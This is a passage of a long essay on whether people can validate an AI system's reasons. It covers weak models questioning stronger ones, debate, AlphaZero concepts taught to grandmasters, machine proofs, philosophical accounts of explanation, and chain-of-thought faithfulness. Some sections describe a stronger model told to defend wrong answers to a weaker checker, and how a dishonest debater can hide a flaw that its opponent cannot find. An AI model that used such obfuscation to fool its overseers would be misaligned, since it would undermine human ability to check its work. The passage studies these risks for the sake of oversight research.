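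Other claims suit questioning much better. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply each side of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so five tests reduce the chance of accepting one to at most about 3%. Zhang and colleagues show that several easy tests can give a better guarantee than one full recalculation in which a person might slip. They assumed their figures for human error and have not tested the method on people.

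The researchers ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, although without the fixed checks that their theorems require. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet had not revised were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6.1% of runs, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model.

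The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on these questions. Gemini accepted 37% of GPT's wrong answers and 73% of its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. If so, questioning may fail precisely when a model's reasons are furthest from the checker's own.

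### Debate

A second model could look for faults so that the checker doesn't have to find the right questions. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method like this in 2018, called "debate", in which two models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them.

Debate is meant to let the judge examine only a small part of the argument. Suppose one debater's argument has a million steps. The debater divides it into ten parts and states what each part establishes. The opponent picks a part it considers wrong, the debater divides that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

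In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers over several rounds, and in some versions the debaters swapped answers. Kirchner and colleagues report that the models were trained only to be persuasive, without using the right answers, and that debates between them helped both people and weaker models judge correctly. This is encouraging because debate is most needed when nobody knows the right answer.

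The wider evidence on debate is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that in several experiments, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time. Many errors with a single human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. But Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which debates between people did not help judges who were short of time.

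Most of these experiments used questions about a story, and the debaters supported their answers with verified quotations. The judge lacked information that the debaters had, but could have understood the story by reading it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about debates over a concept that the judge could not grasp.

Debate also depends on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this with a single language model trying to persuade people. The model persuaded people who were unsure of the answer equally well whether it argued for a truth or a falsehood. Its arguments for falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. This does not refute debate, because an opponent might have exposed some of the false arguments, but it suggests that unsure judges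 would depend heavily on that opponent.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where the opponent lacks the computing power to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use the example of deciding whether a number is prime.

It is often easy to show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is different, so 8,051 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. Computers can do the same for numbers with hundreds of digits, whose factors may be practically impossible to find.

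Suppose a debater claims that such a number, the product of two huge primes, is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can work out that there is a false claim but has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, so the debater who is wrong will probably win. That debater may not know which claim is false either. In this example the opponent could show the judge the remainder, but many disputes have no such shortcut.

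Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply by having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true, for example 99% for each of the 100 ranges, instead of picking out the false one. A debater who can't tell the false claim from the true ones can't exploit these estimates.

Small errors could still add up, since 100 estimates that are each wrong by 1% could together be wrong by 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if the debater hides the flaw again in the next round, the opponent's estimate will be wrong by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of claims. For 100 claims, that is at most 0.01% each, or 1% in total.

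This makes hiding a flaw less rewarding but doesn't reveal the flaw. It may also disadvantage an honest debater whose argument is alien, because an opponent that can't distinguish a sound argument of this kind from a flawed one will presumably give both similar estimates. Researchers would also have to show that training can produce opponents whose estimates are accurate enough.

### Questions without an agreed answer

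All these methods assume that a claim is either true or false. Soundness means rejecting false claims, so it has no clear meaning for a judgement that reasonable people dispute. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements, creative work and questions about preferences from their guarantees. The training methods have the same problem, because Merlin needs correct labels and Kirchner and colleagues' verifier learned from problems with known answers.

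Random checks are also less useful for judging parole decisions. A random check has a known chance of finding a clash in a schedule, but there is no list of requirements that every unfair parole decision must violate. In a debate over such a decision, both sides may have a good case, and the more persuasive side may win for that reason alone.

Some theorists avoid the problem by treating human judgements as the definition of a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues describe formal work on debate that does this, with a program as the verifier that consults a person only occasionally. This approach could work if people largely agree and their answers don't change with the phrasing of the question. If they disagree, the result depends on whom the program consults. If the debaters can change people's minds, they can also change what counts as correct.

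Many decisions, like the chemotherapy recommendation that Véliz and colleagues describe, combine facts with judgements of this kind. Questioning could test a system's claim about how much longer the patient would live, but not its judgement that the extra time is worth the pain.

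## The view that people can learn the machine's concepts

People who question an AI system can use only the concepts they already have. Some researchers would rather teach people new ones. They suspect that many reasons that seem alien are only unfamiliar, as a chess opening is to someone who has never studied it, and that a person who learns the concept behind a decision can judge the decision directly.

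Most of the evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from board games. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game, which players still discuss, startled Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022), AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make that move.

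DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal state. If a program and people independently develop many of the same concepts, people may be able to learn the program's other concepts too. This is only a hope, though, because researchers know how to look only for familiar concepts.

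### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The network scores positions and suggests moves, and the search uses these scores and suggestions to explore how the game might continue. Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the two layers the researchers used. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, which is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

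In a toy version with three numbers per position, suppose the continuation AlphaZero prefers leads to (2, 5, 1) and one it rejects leads to (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) give the preferred continuation a score of 5 and the rejected one 3, so they may represent something AlphaZero is aiming for. Many other weights would also put the preferred continuation ahead, so Schut and colleagues looked for the weights with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. They required the preferred continuation to score at least as high at every step as rejected ones that branched off at several points. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

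They applied this to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. A concept that matters in such positions is probably one that AlphaZero learned late.

This produced many candidate concepts, some of which people already knew or which applied to only one position. To find concepts that could be taught, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. These students improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so the examples probably taught some general chess along with the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

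The researchers then tested each direction for novelty by trying to rebuild it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score measures what appears in people's games, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent, and the score would count that idea as new.

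### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but no verbal explanation or label for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

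| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the published scores imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Luck would still be an unlikely explanation for the gain, but the evidence against it would be much weaker than the paper suggests.

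A bigger problem is that the researchers describe no comparison group of players. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a comparison, but no grandmaster studied ordinary puzzles between the two tests. Anyone who has just seen a dozen solutions that break the usual rules will be more inclined to look past the natural move, whether or not they have grasped a particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unobvious moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

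One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The player moved a bishop to e3, which develops the piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, prepares for a trade a few moves later, when White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. White is better after the trade because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be losing if the pawn were not there.

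This is close to what supporters of the view hope for. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and exposed kings, so once they see the line they can judge it without relying on AlphaZero's authority. They can replay it with the pawn on its original square and see what goes wrong.

The concept itself is harder to define. In another puzzle for it, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn beside its own king, and Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and described one idea as useful but "not natural". The player may have learned something that nobody can yet put into words, or may just have become more willing to consider strange moves.

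### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. It scored each move using KataGo, a program stronger than any person. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning with its own choice and 52% with the player's move, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the 3-point difference.

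They measured novelty by subtracting from 60 the number of the first move that made a game differ from every earlier game in the collection. A game that first differs at move 10 therefore scores 50.

The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before then, new moves scored on average about 0.61 points below other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points below.

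The evidence is fairly good that players learned something they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues set aside the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found a similar rise in quality among the rest. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had reached a position nobody had seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices.

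It is weaker evidence about the cause, since other things also changed in Go after 2016. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps identify the cause. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not significantly improve, while their peers with access did. The same review reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones in a study by Choi and colleagues. That study, also described in the University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, covered nearly 750,000 moves.

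None of this shows that the players' new ideas are sound. The study used KataGo for scoring, so it measures how far professionals have moved towards the judgement of programs like KataGo. Go programs have blind spots, and if these programs share a mistake, players who copied it would appear to have improved. Games between professionals can't show whether the ideas are sound either, because both players study with the same programs.

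Players have also learned only part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, at 5,185. On the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Some of that gap comes from the amount of computation the program does, which teaching can't pass on to people.

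### Mathematicians digest machine proofs

Someone who understands a mathematical proof can usually shorten it, generalise it or use its ideas to prove something else. Being able to do this is a better sign of understanding than agreeing with the machine.

Mathematicians have already learned a machine's concepts in the case of an OpenAI result about distances. The result concerns how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points. A three-by-three square grid, for example, has 12 such pairs. Paul Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, no arrangement could produce many more such pairs than a suitably scaled square grid. OpenAI's model found a counterexample. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model built a highly symmetrical grid in a kind of higher dimension and flattened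 it onto the sheet, like a shadow.

Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians then wrote a short version of the proof that is simpler and somewhat more general than the original. They also traced the proof's crucial ideas to earlier human work, at least in retrospect. One of them, Will Sawin, has improved on the model's construction. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*, he says the original proof looked much like a mathematician's, although an experienced reader could tell from its organisation that it wasn't. The proof surprised people because nobody had combined those ideas in that way, and once specialists had read it, they could take it further than the model had.

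Other machine proofs have been harder to read. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results at once, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, that paper ran to 49 pages, and a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had summarised the argument in half a page. He also called OpenAI's papers on the result horribly written. His summary suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the writing, though half a page might not be enough for non-specialists, because a summary for specialists can leave out everything they already know.

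Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, had less success with a paper Claude had written on a related problem. He gave up after two hours, saying there was something in it but it was too complicated and not human. Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, now asks a model to explain the new ideas and the overall plan instead of starting with the papers, then tries to fill in the details on his own. This could save a lot of time, and working out the details himself gives him some protection if the model's explanation is wrong.

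Alpöge had not released an ordinary paper on his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide to it with the help of AI. By 22 November his second version was 265 pages long, and a central step still relied on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. These gaps in the explanation do not weaken the case for the theorem, because Lean's checkers had accepted the whole proof.

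The ideas in the proof may still turn out to be familiar. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, thinks it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures linking distant areas of mathematics. According to Vedomosti's Russian summary of a Financial Times report, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. If she is right, the proof is unfamiliar mainly in its length and in how it combines known ideas, and people have a reasonable chance of learning it.

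### What normally surrounds a proof

Tao thinks a machine's proof can pass every check and still be hard to learn from because it lacks the surrounding knowledge he calls the "penumbra" of a proof. A mathematician gains this knowledge by spending months or years on approaches that fail and gradually finding out why they fail. The published paper contains only the end of this process, but its author knows which steps matter and which are technical details, and writes accordingly.

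In a lecture at this year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages. Someone has to produce a proof, verify it and explain it. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result, and finally it has to become part of the theory and of what students learn. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot handle the rest alone.

AI companies could also try to publish the work that led to a result. Anthropic has released an account of how Claude reached one mathematical result, including a failed approach and a section on what the system coordinating the work did and did not supply. It also released an annotated transcript, *How the one-half result was found*. The notes show that the model argued, fifty minutes in, that the quantity it had been asked to study was zero wherever anyone could compute it, so there was nothing to fit.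 About an hour and a half later, after 37 minutes with almost no output, it wrote out the whole argument at once.

A reader can learn from this why one approach failed, which most published papers leave out. The reader can learn much less about where the successful idea came from, because the transcript contains almost nothing from those 37 minutes.

### Learning a concept and judging it

Even if people can be taught a machine's concepts, this may not validate its reasons. Suppose radiologists studied hundreds of chest X-rays alongside the outputs of DeGrave and colleagues' network, until they could predict its answers on new images. They might have learned to recognise COVID-19 or to look at the side marker. Their scores would improve in either case, because the test measures agreement with the network.

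Learning the concept would still be useful if the radiologists could say what they had learned, because they could then dismiss it if it was the marker. If it was a pattern in the diaphragm, they would still need evidence from outside the network. Chess players can get such evidence by playing out the line and mathematicians by checking the proof, but doctors may have to wait years for it.

A concept extracted in this way also may not be the reason for AlphaZero's move. A direction can separate the continuations AlphaZero chooses from those it rejects without having caused the choice. A more direct test would be to remove the direction and check whether the move changes, similar to the deletions Nanda and colleagues made in the network that adds.

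In the grandmaster study, Schut and colleagues considered only concepts that a single direction can represent, and kept only those that another network could learn from examples. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's reasons people could learn, or about alien reasons in general. Some of the discarded concepts were already known, so not all were beyond human understanding, but a concept that nobody could teach would have been discarded before any grandmaster saw it.

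Some reasons may be impossible to teach because they have no short description. For example, there are 2²⁰ possible rules for answering yes or no in each of 20 cases, a little over a million, but only 1,023 strings of fewer than ten zeros and ones to describe them. So in any given language, fewer than one rule in a thousand can have a description that short. Most of the others have no description much shorter than a list of all 20 answers.

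This argument doesn't show that trained networks' reasons are usually of this kind, because training doesn't select a network's rules at random and data about the world contain many regularities. Some of their reasons might be, since a chess move can be best only because thousands of separate variations happen to work out, with no principle behind them. Length alone is a poor guide to which reasons are of this kind, as Radziwiłł's half page suggests, and it is too early to tell how short the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could become.

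Time also limits who can learn a machine's concepts. The people who have learned most from machines so far are world champions and leading specialists, working on a few examples each. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found in October that an OpenAI proof bore directly on his research. He told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof. A hospital doctor is unlikely to have weeks to learn what a network has found in the diaphragm, and would have to rely on specialists who had done so.

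## The view that a machine's reasons cannot be validated

If radiologists learned what a network had found in the diaphragm, they might be able to tell other doctors whether it was a sign of disease. Some philosophers think a classifier has no reasons to report. Others suspect that a machine could have reasons nobody can put into human terms. A theorem also shows that if people rightly trust a system never to be wrong, it must fail to solve some problems that those people can solve.

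### Whether a classifier has reasons

Philosophers disagree about what makes something a person's reason for acting. Some say a person acts for a reason when mental states such as a belief and a desire cause the action in the right way. Others say a reason shows what made the action seem worth doing to the person. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that neither account fits a classifier.

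A network's internal states cause its outputs. But people who act for a reason also take that reason to count in favour of what they do, and Graff finds it unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground such an attitude. The second kind of account requires a decision-maker with concerns we can recognise. It can explain the corrupt minister's sugar tax because we understand why she might want to help her husband's company. Graff thinks opaque models don't meet this condition, and would rather call the output of explanation tools causal. Talk of reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on a system too much.

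Even if this is right, validation may still be possible, because an operative reason in this sense only has to be a cause. Nobody thinks a smoke alarm has reasons, but a householder can find out whether smoke or steam from the shower set it off, and smoke is evidence of fire whether or not the alarm understands that. Likewise, DeGrave and colleagues could show that the side marker raised a COVID-19 score and that the marker has nothing to do with disease.

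### The clerk who explains the judge

In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to the tools people use to explain opaque models. Their main example is LIME, which explains one decision at a time by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near that case.

They imagine a network that admits students to a law school based on an entrance test and average grades. The boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, and LIME approximates part of it with a straight line. A line that fits well for test scores around 165 would imply that an applicant who scored 175 needed average grades of only about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. LIME could draw another line for her, but then two rejected applicants might compare explanations and find that each explanation implied the other applicant should have been admitted.

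Babic and Cohen compare such tools to a judge's clerk. A prisoner asks why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner he was refused because he didn't have one. The clerk might also have noticed that everyone who got parole wore a blue T-shirt. A diploma sounds like a proper reason to grant parole, but it may have played no part in the decision, and earning one may not help the prisoner next time.

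The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks a legitimate reason is enough. In her example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that her credit score was too low if that was true, even if its system hadn't used the score. Babic and Cohen reply with a story about two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the other pilot that the gap between them had grown too large. Either would be a good reason to slow down. But the next time the cloud thickens, the second pilot won't expect the leader to slow down, and they may crash.

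This is a strong case against accepting just any justifying reason, but it doesn't show that a machine's operative reasons cannot be identified. Babic and Cohen accept that simple, readable models can provide an equivalent of motivating reasons. For example, if a law school combines two scores and admits everyone whose combined score reaches a threshold, a rejected applicant knows that raising either score enough would change the result.

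### Justification without an explanation

Readable models are hard to build for images and text. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) therefore ask whether people can justify what an opaque system does, instead of asking for its motivating reasons. They argue that post hoc tools are presented as revealing motivating reasons but provide normative reasons at most.

They illustrate the difference with a man who fears he has caught a disease and gives blood so that the donation service will test him. His wish to be tested explains his action but doesn't justify it, because he puts other patients at risk when his doctor could have tested him. For a system that ranks patients for kidney transplants, a justification might cite each patient's need and chances of survival, and would also have to address how the ranking treats different racial groups. People would have to supply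 this justification themselves, since tools like LIME do not reliably track moral considerations.

Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeal court, which reviews a trial judge's stated reasons without trying to discover what actually motivated the judge. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable system without understanding it. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, which treated the same practice as a concession to the fact that judges may not know their own motives, and argued that there was no need to make that concession for algorithms.

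Justifiability also leaves out half of validation, because it doesn't establish which reason actually produced the decision. The earlier article describes a racist judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never uses that ground against white defendants. Each sentence looks proper on its own. Comparing outcomes between groups, as the newer paper recommends, would probably expose this judge, but it might not expose a network that relied on side markers until a hospital with different markers started using the network.

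### Treating the system as if it had beliefs

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that present a network's decisions as a person's reasons. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, which is much easier than following its code. Zerilli thinks attributing beliefs to networks is justified because it makes their behaviour easier to predict, and he does not claim that they literally have beliefs.

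In his example, a network scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. If people could state the generalisations it had learned, such as "serious offence and over 21 means high risk", they could predict its scores for new prisoners. If one of those generalisations linked Hispanic heritage with criminality, a prisoner could challenge the score without knowing the network's weights.

LIME, for example, showed that a network was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Zerilli rephrases this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, which anyone can see is a bad reason.

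He also points out that tools of this type vary one feature while holding the others constant. This makes the comparison with the clerk somewhat unfair. The clerk only looks at past decisions, but a clerk who could have the judge rehear the case with a diploma added would soon learn whether the diploma mattered. The tools run this kind of test, so they gather evidence about which reasons actually produced a decision, even if a straight line may misdescribe how those reasons combine.

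Accurate prediction isn't enough to validate an explanation, though. Zerilli allows that an explanation might predict risk scores accurately by citing race even if the model never used it, as ProPublica's account of COMPAS may have done. He thinks such an explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable. But a defendant who relied on it would challenge the score on the wrong grounds. To find the reason the model actually used, someone would have to change the recorded race while keeping age and criminal history the same.

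Part of Zerilli's case is that people's decisions are opaque too. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects that comparison, partly because people can regulate their behaviour by the reasons they give, whereas a heat map doesn't regulate the network it describes. For example, a parole officer who cites the seriousness of the offence when refusing parole will feel some pressure to treat the next serious offender the same way.

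Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who act on a system's advice need explanations in terms of reasons. They imagine a hiring system that ranks April, a Black woman, last. If the system rejects her automatically because of her race, there may be nobody to hold responsible. They would often have a person make the final decision. In this example that person is a manager called Herbert, who they argue can be responsible for the decision only if he can get an explanation of the ranking.

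A system's reasons are especially useful when a manager disagrees with its recommendation. The system may recommend the best decision given its own information, while the manager knows something that, combined with that information, would show the recommendation to be terrible. He can't combine them without knowing the system's reasons.

This is a good argument that Herbert needs to know what drove the ranking, but it doesn't show that the system can tell him. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the moral motives for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. But a causal explanation might be enough for Herbert. If he learned that April's postcode had lowered her score, he could combine that with what he knew about her, whether or not anyone called the postcode a reason.

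Reasons unlike human ones are a bigger problem for this defence. Zerilli says that his explanations help only people who already know the standards of the field, such as what counts as competent chess or fair sentencing. He accepts that a system may rely on a counterintuitive correlation that nobody can explain. People would then know the system's reason but be unable to assess it, though he thinks it would be rash to dismiss the correlation for that alone.

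### Content that nobody can translate

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that language models do have beliefs. Their 2025 work *Going Whole Hog* starts from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question suggests knowledge, and knowledge suggests belief, so they conclude that these models have a full range of cognitive states. They end by speculating that the models may have "alien" contents, thoughts outside human conceptual schemes.

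Their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, argued that what a system's states are about depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its history. The chest X-rays can illustrate this. Since the positive and negative images came from separate collections, training a network to identify the collection would have used the same images and labels as training it to detect COVID-19. The two networks could have identical weights, so someone who read only the weights could not tell which network was meant to detect the disease and which was meant to identify the collection.

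If a model had a thought we couldn't express, we might still find the internal state that carried it. But we couldn't say what the thought meant, so we couldn't say what would count for or against it.

The best-known reply is in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Davidson argued that to treat a creature's sounds as speech, we have to attribute particular beliefs and meanings to it, which is already a form of translation. If we can't even begin to translate the sounds, then in his view we have no grounds for thinking that the creature is speaking or has thoughts of that kind.

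In support, Davidson argued that a foreign conceptual scheme would presumably be a language whose sentences were largely true but untranslatable. But we explain what makes a sentence in another language true by translating it. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. He concluded that we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

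That reasoning covers only total failure, and Davidson gave a separate argument about partial failure. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. Either the friend misjudged the mast's position, or they use "yawl" differently than we do. We can tell which only by assuming that we agree about most other things. Davidson inferred that we could never have grounds to judge someone's concepts radically different from our own, because the more disagreement we find, the less reason we have to trust our translation.

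This makes it harder to claim that a machine has a wholly alien scheme, but it doesn't show that every concept can be translated. A program could share most of our concepts and have a few that we can't express. AlphaZero may be an example, since researchers found many human chess concepts in it but struggled to describe some of the others. Thomas Nagel also objected in *The View from Nowhere* that people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine could use similar reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that nothing was beyond their understanding.

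Researchers also do not need a translation to discover an operative reason in a network. They can find a pattern, delete it and see whether the decision changes, even if the pattern does not count as a thought in Davidson's sense. The sceptic may still be right about some patterns, and people could judge those only by their track record. If the system could also supply a certificate, people could use it to confirm the answer, but not to validate the reason that led to it.

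### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and prove that no system can have all three of these properties:

- **Accurate.** The system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trusted.** A certain group of people assume that the system is accurate. They may be right or wrong about this.
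- **Human-level.** Whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts famous results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. In the simplest version, a system *A* examines computer programs and reports whether they always stop or could run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program *G* that works as follows:

1. *G* asks *A* whether *G* always stops.
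2. If *A* says that it does, *G* runs forever.
3. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

If *A* reported that *G* always stops, *G* would run forever and *A* would be wrong. An accurate *A* therefore can't report this, and *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can use this argument to prove that *G* always stops, even though *A* can never report it.

This version assumes that *A* itself always finishes and involves no chance. The full proof avoids both assumptions by giving *G* two inputs, a program *P* and a record of *A* examining *P*:

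1. *G* checks that the record is valid and stops if it isn't.
2. If the record ends with *A* saying that *P* always stops, *G* runs *P* on the same two inputs and returns the result with "Not" in front.
3. Otherwise *G* returns 0.

If *A* is accurate, *G* runs only programs that stop, so *G* always stops. Suppose there were a record of *A* outputting that *G* always stops. Someone could give *G* its own code and that record. *G* would then have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible because adding a word changes the output. So no such record can exist. This also rules out a system that gives the answer only occasionally, since a single run that gave it would produce a record.

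Panigrahy and Sharan apply related constructions to two other tasks:

| Task | What the system has to decide | A case it cannot solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program verification | Whether a program always stops | A program that does |
| Planning | Whether any sequence of moves reaches a goal | A goal that no moves can reach |
| Graph reachability | Whether a path joins two points in a finite network | Two unconnected points, if the system has too little time |

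A program becomes a planning problem when each state of the computation is treated as a position, each step as a move, and stopping as the goal. The last task limits the system's speed. Suppose a program queries *A* on whether the program will still be running after a million steps, stops if *A* outputs yes, and otherwise runs forever. If *A* output yes early, the program would stop early and *A* would be wrong. An accurate *A* must therefore use nearly all of the million steps or abstain, while a person who trusts *A* has a short proof that the program will still be running.

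The result also applies to checking whether programs enter harmful states, provided that *A* always finishes and does not enter such states itself. Another version requires calibration instead of perfect accuracy. Calibration here means that the system's stated probabilities are within 25 percentage points of the true ones. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably stops at least 99% of the time, but the system always abstains on it.

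### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that people reason better than machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does. They note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Developers could also build a new version that solves *G*, although the same method would produce another program that the new version can't solve.

A person can solve the problem only by assuming that *A* is accurate. Another machine that made the same assumption could give the same proof, so the proof isn't specifically human. Similarly, Bob can truthfully say "Alice will never assert this sentence" and Alice can't, but we can infer very little about Alice's intelligence from that.

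The definition of accuracy is also extremely strict. A network that reads chest X-rays makes mistakes, so it isn't accurate in this sense, and even a test of 3,000 cases without an error could not show that it was. The calibrated version allows some error, but it still concerns whether programs stop, not diagnosis.

The theorem concerns questions that a system can't answer, and when *A* abstains on *G*, there is no decision to validate. When *A* does answer a question, the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from checking that answer. For example, anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that 8,051 is not prime, even if the program that found those factors is often wrong about other numbers.

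## Whether the stated reason is the one that produced the decision

A language model usually gives a reason with its advice, either in the chain of thought it writes before answering or in an explanation afterwards. If this text reliably stated the reason that produced the decision, people could often validate the decision by reading the text, without examining the network or asking for a proof. Many researchers write as though it does. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

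### Planting a reason and looking for it

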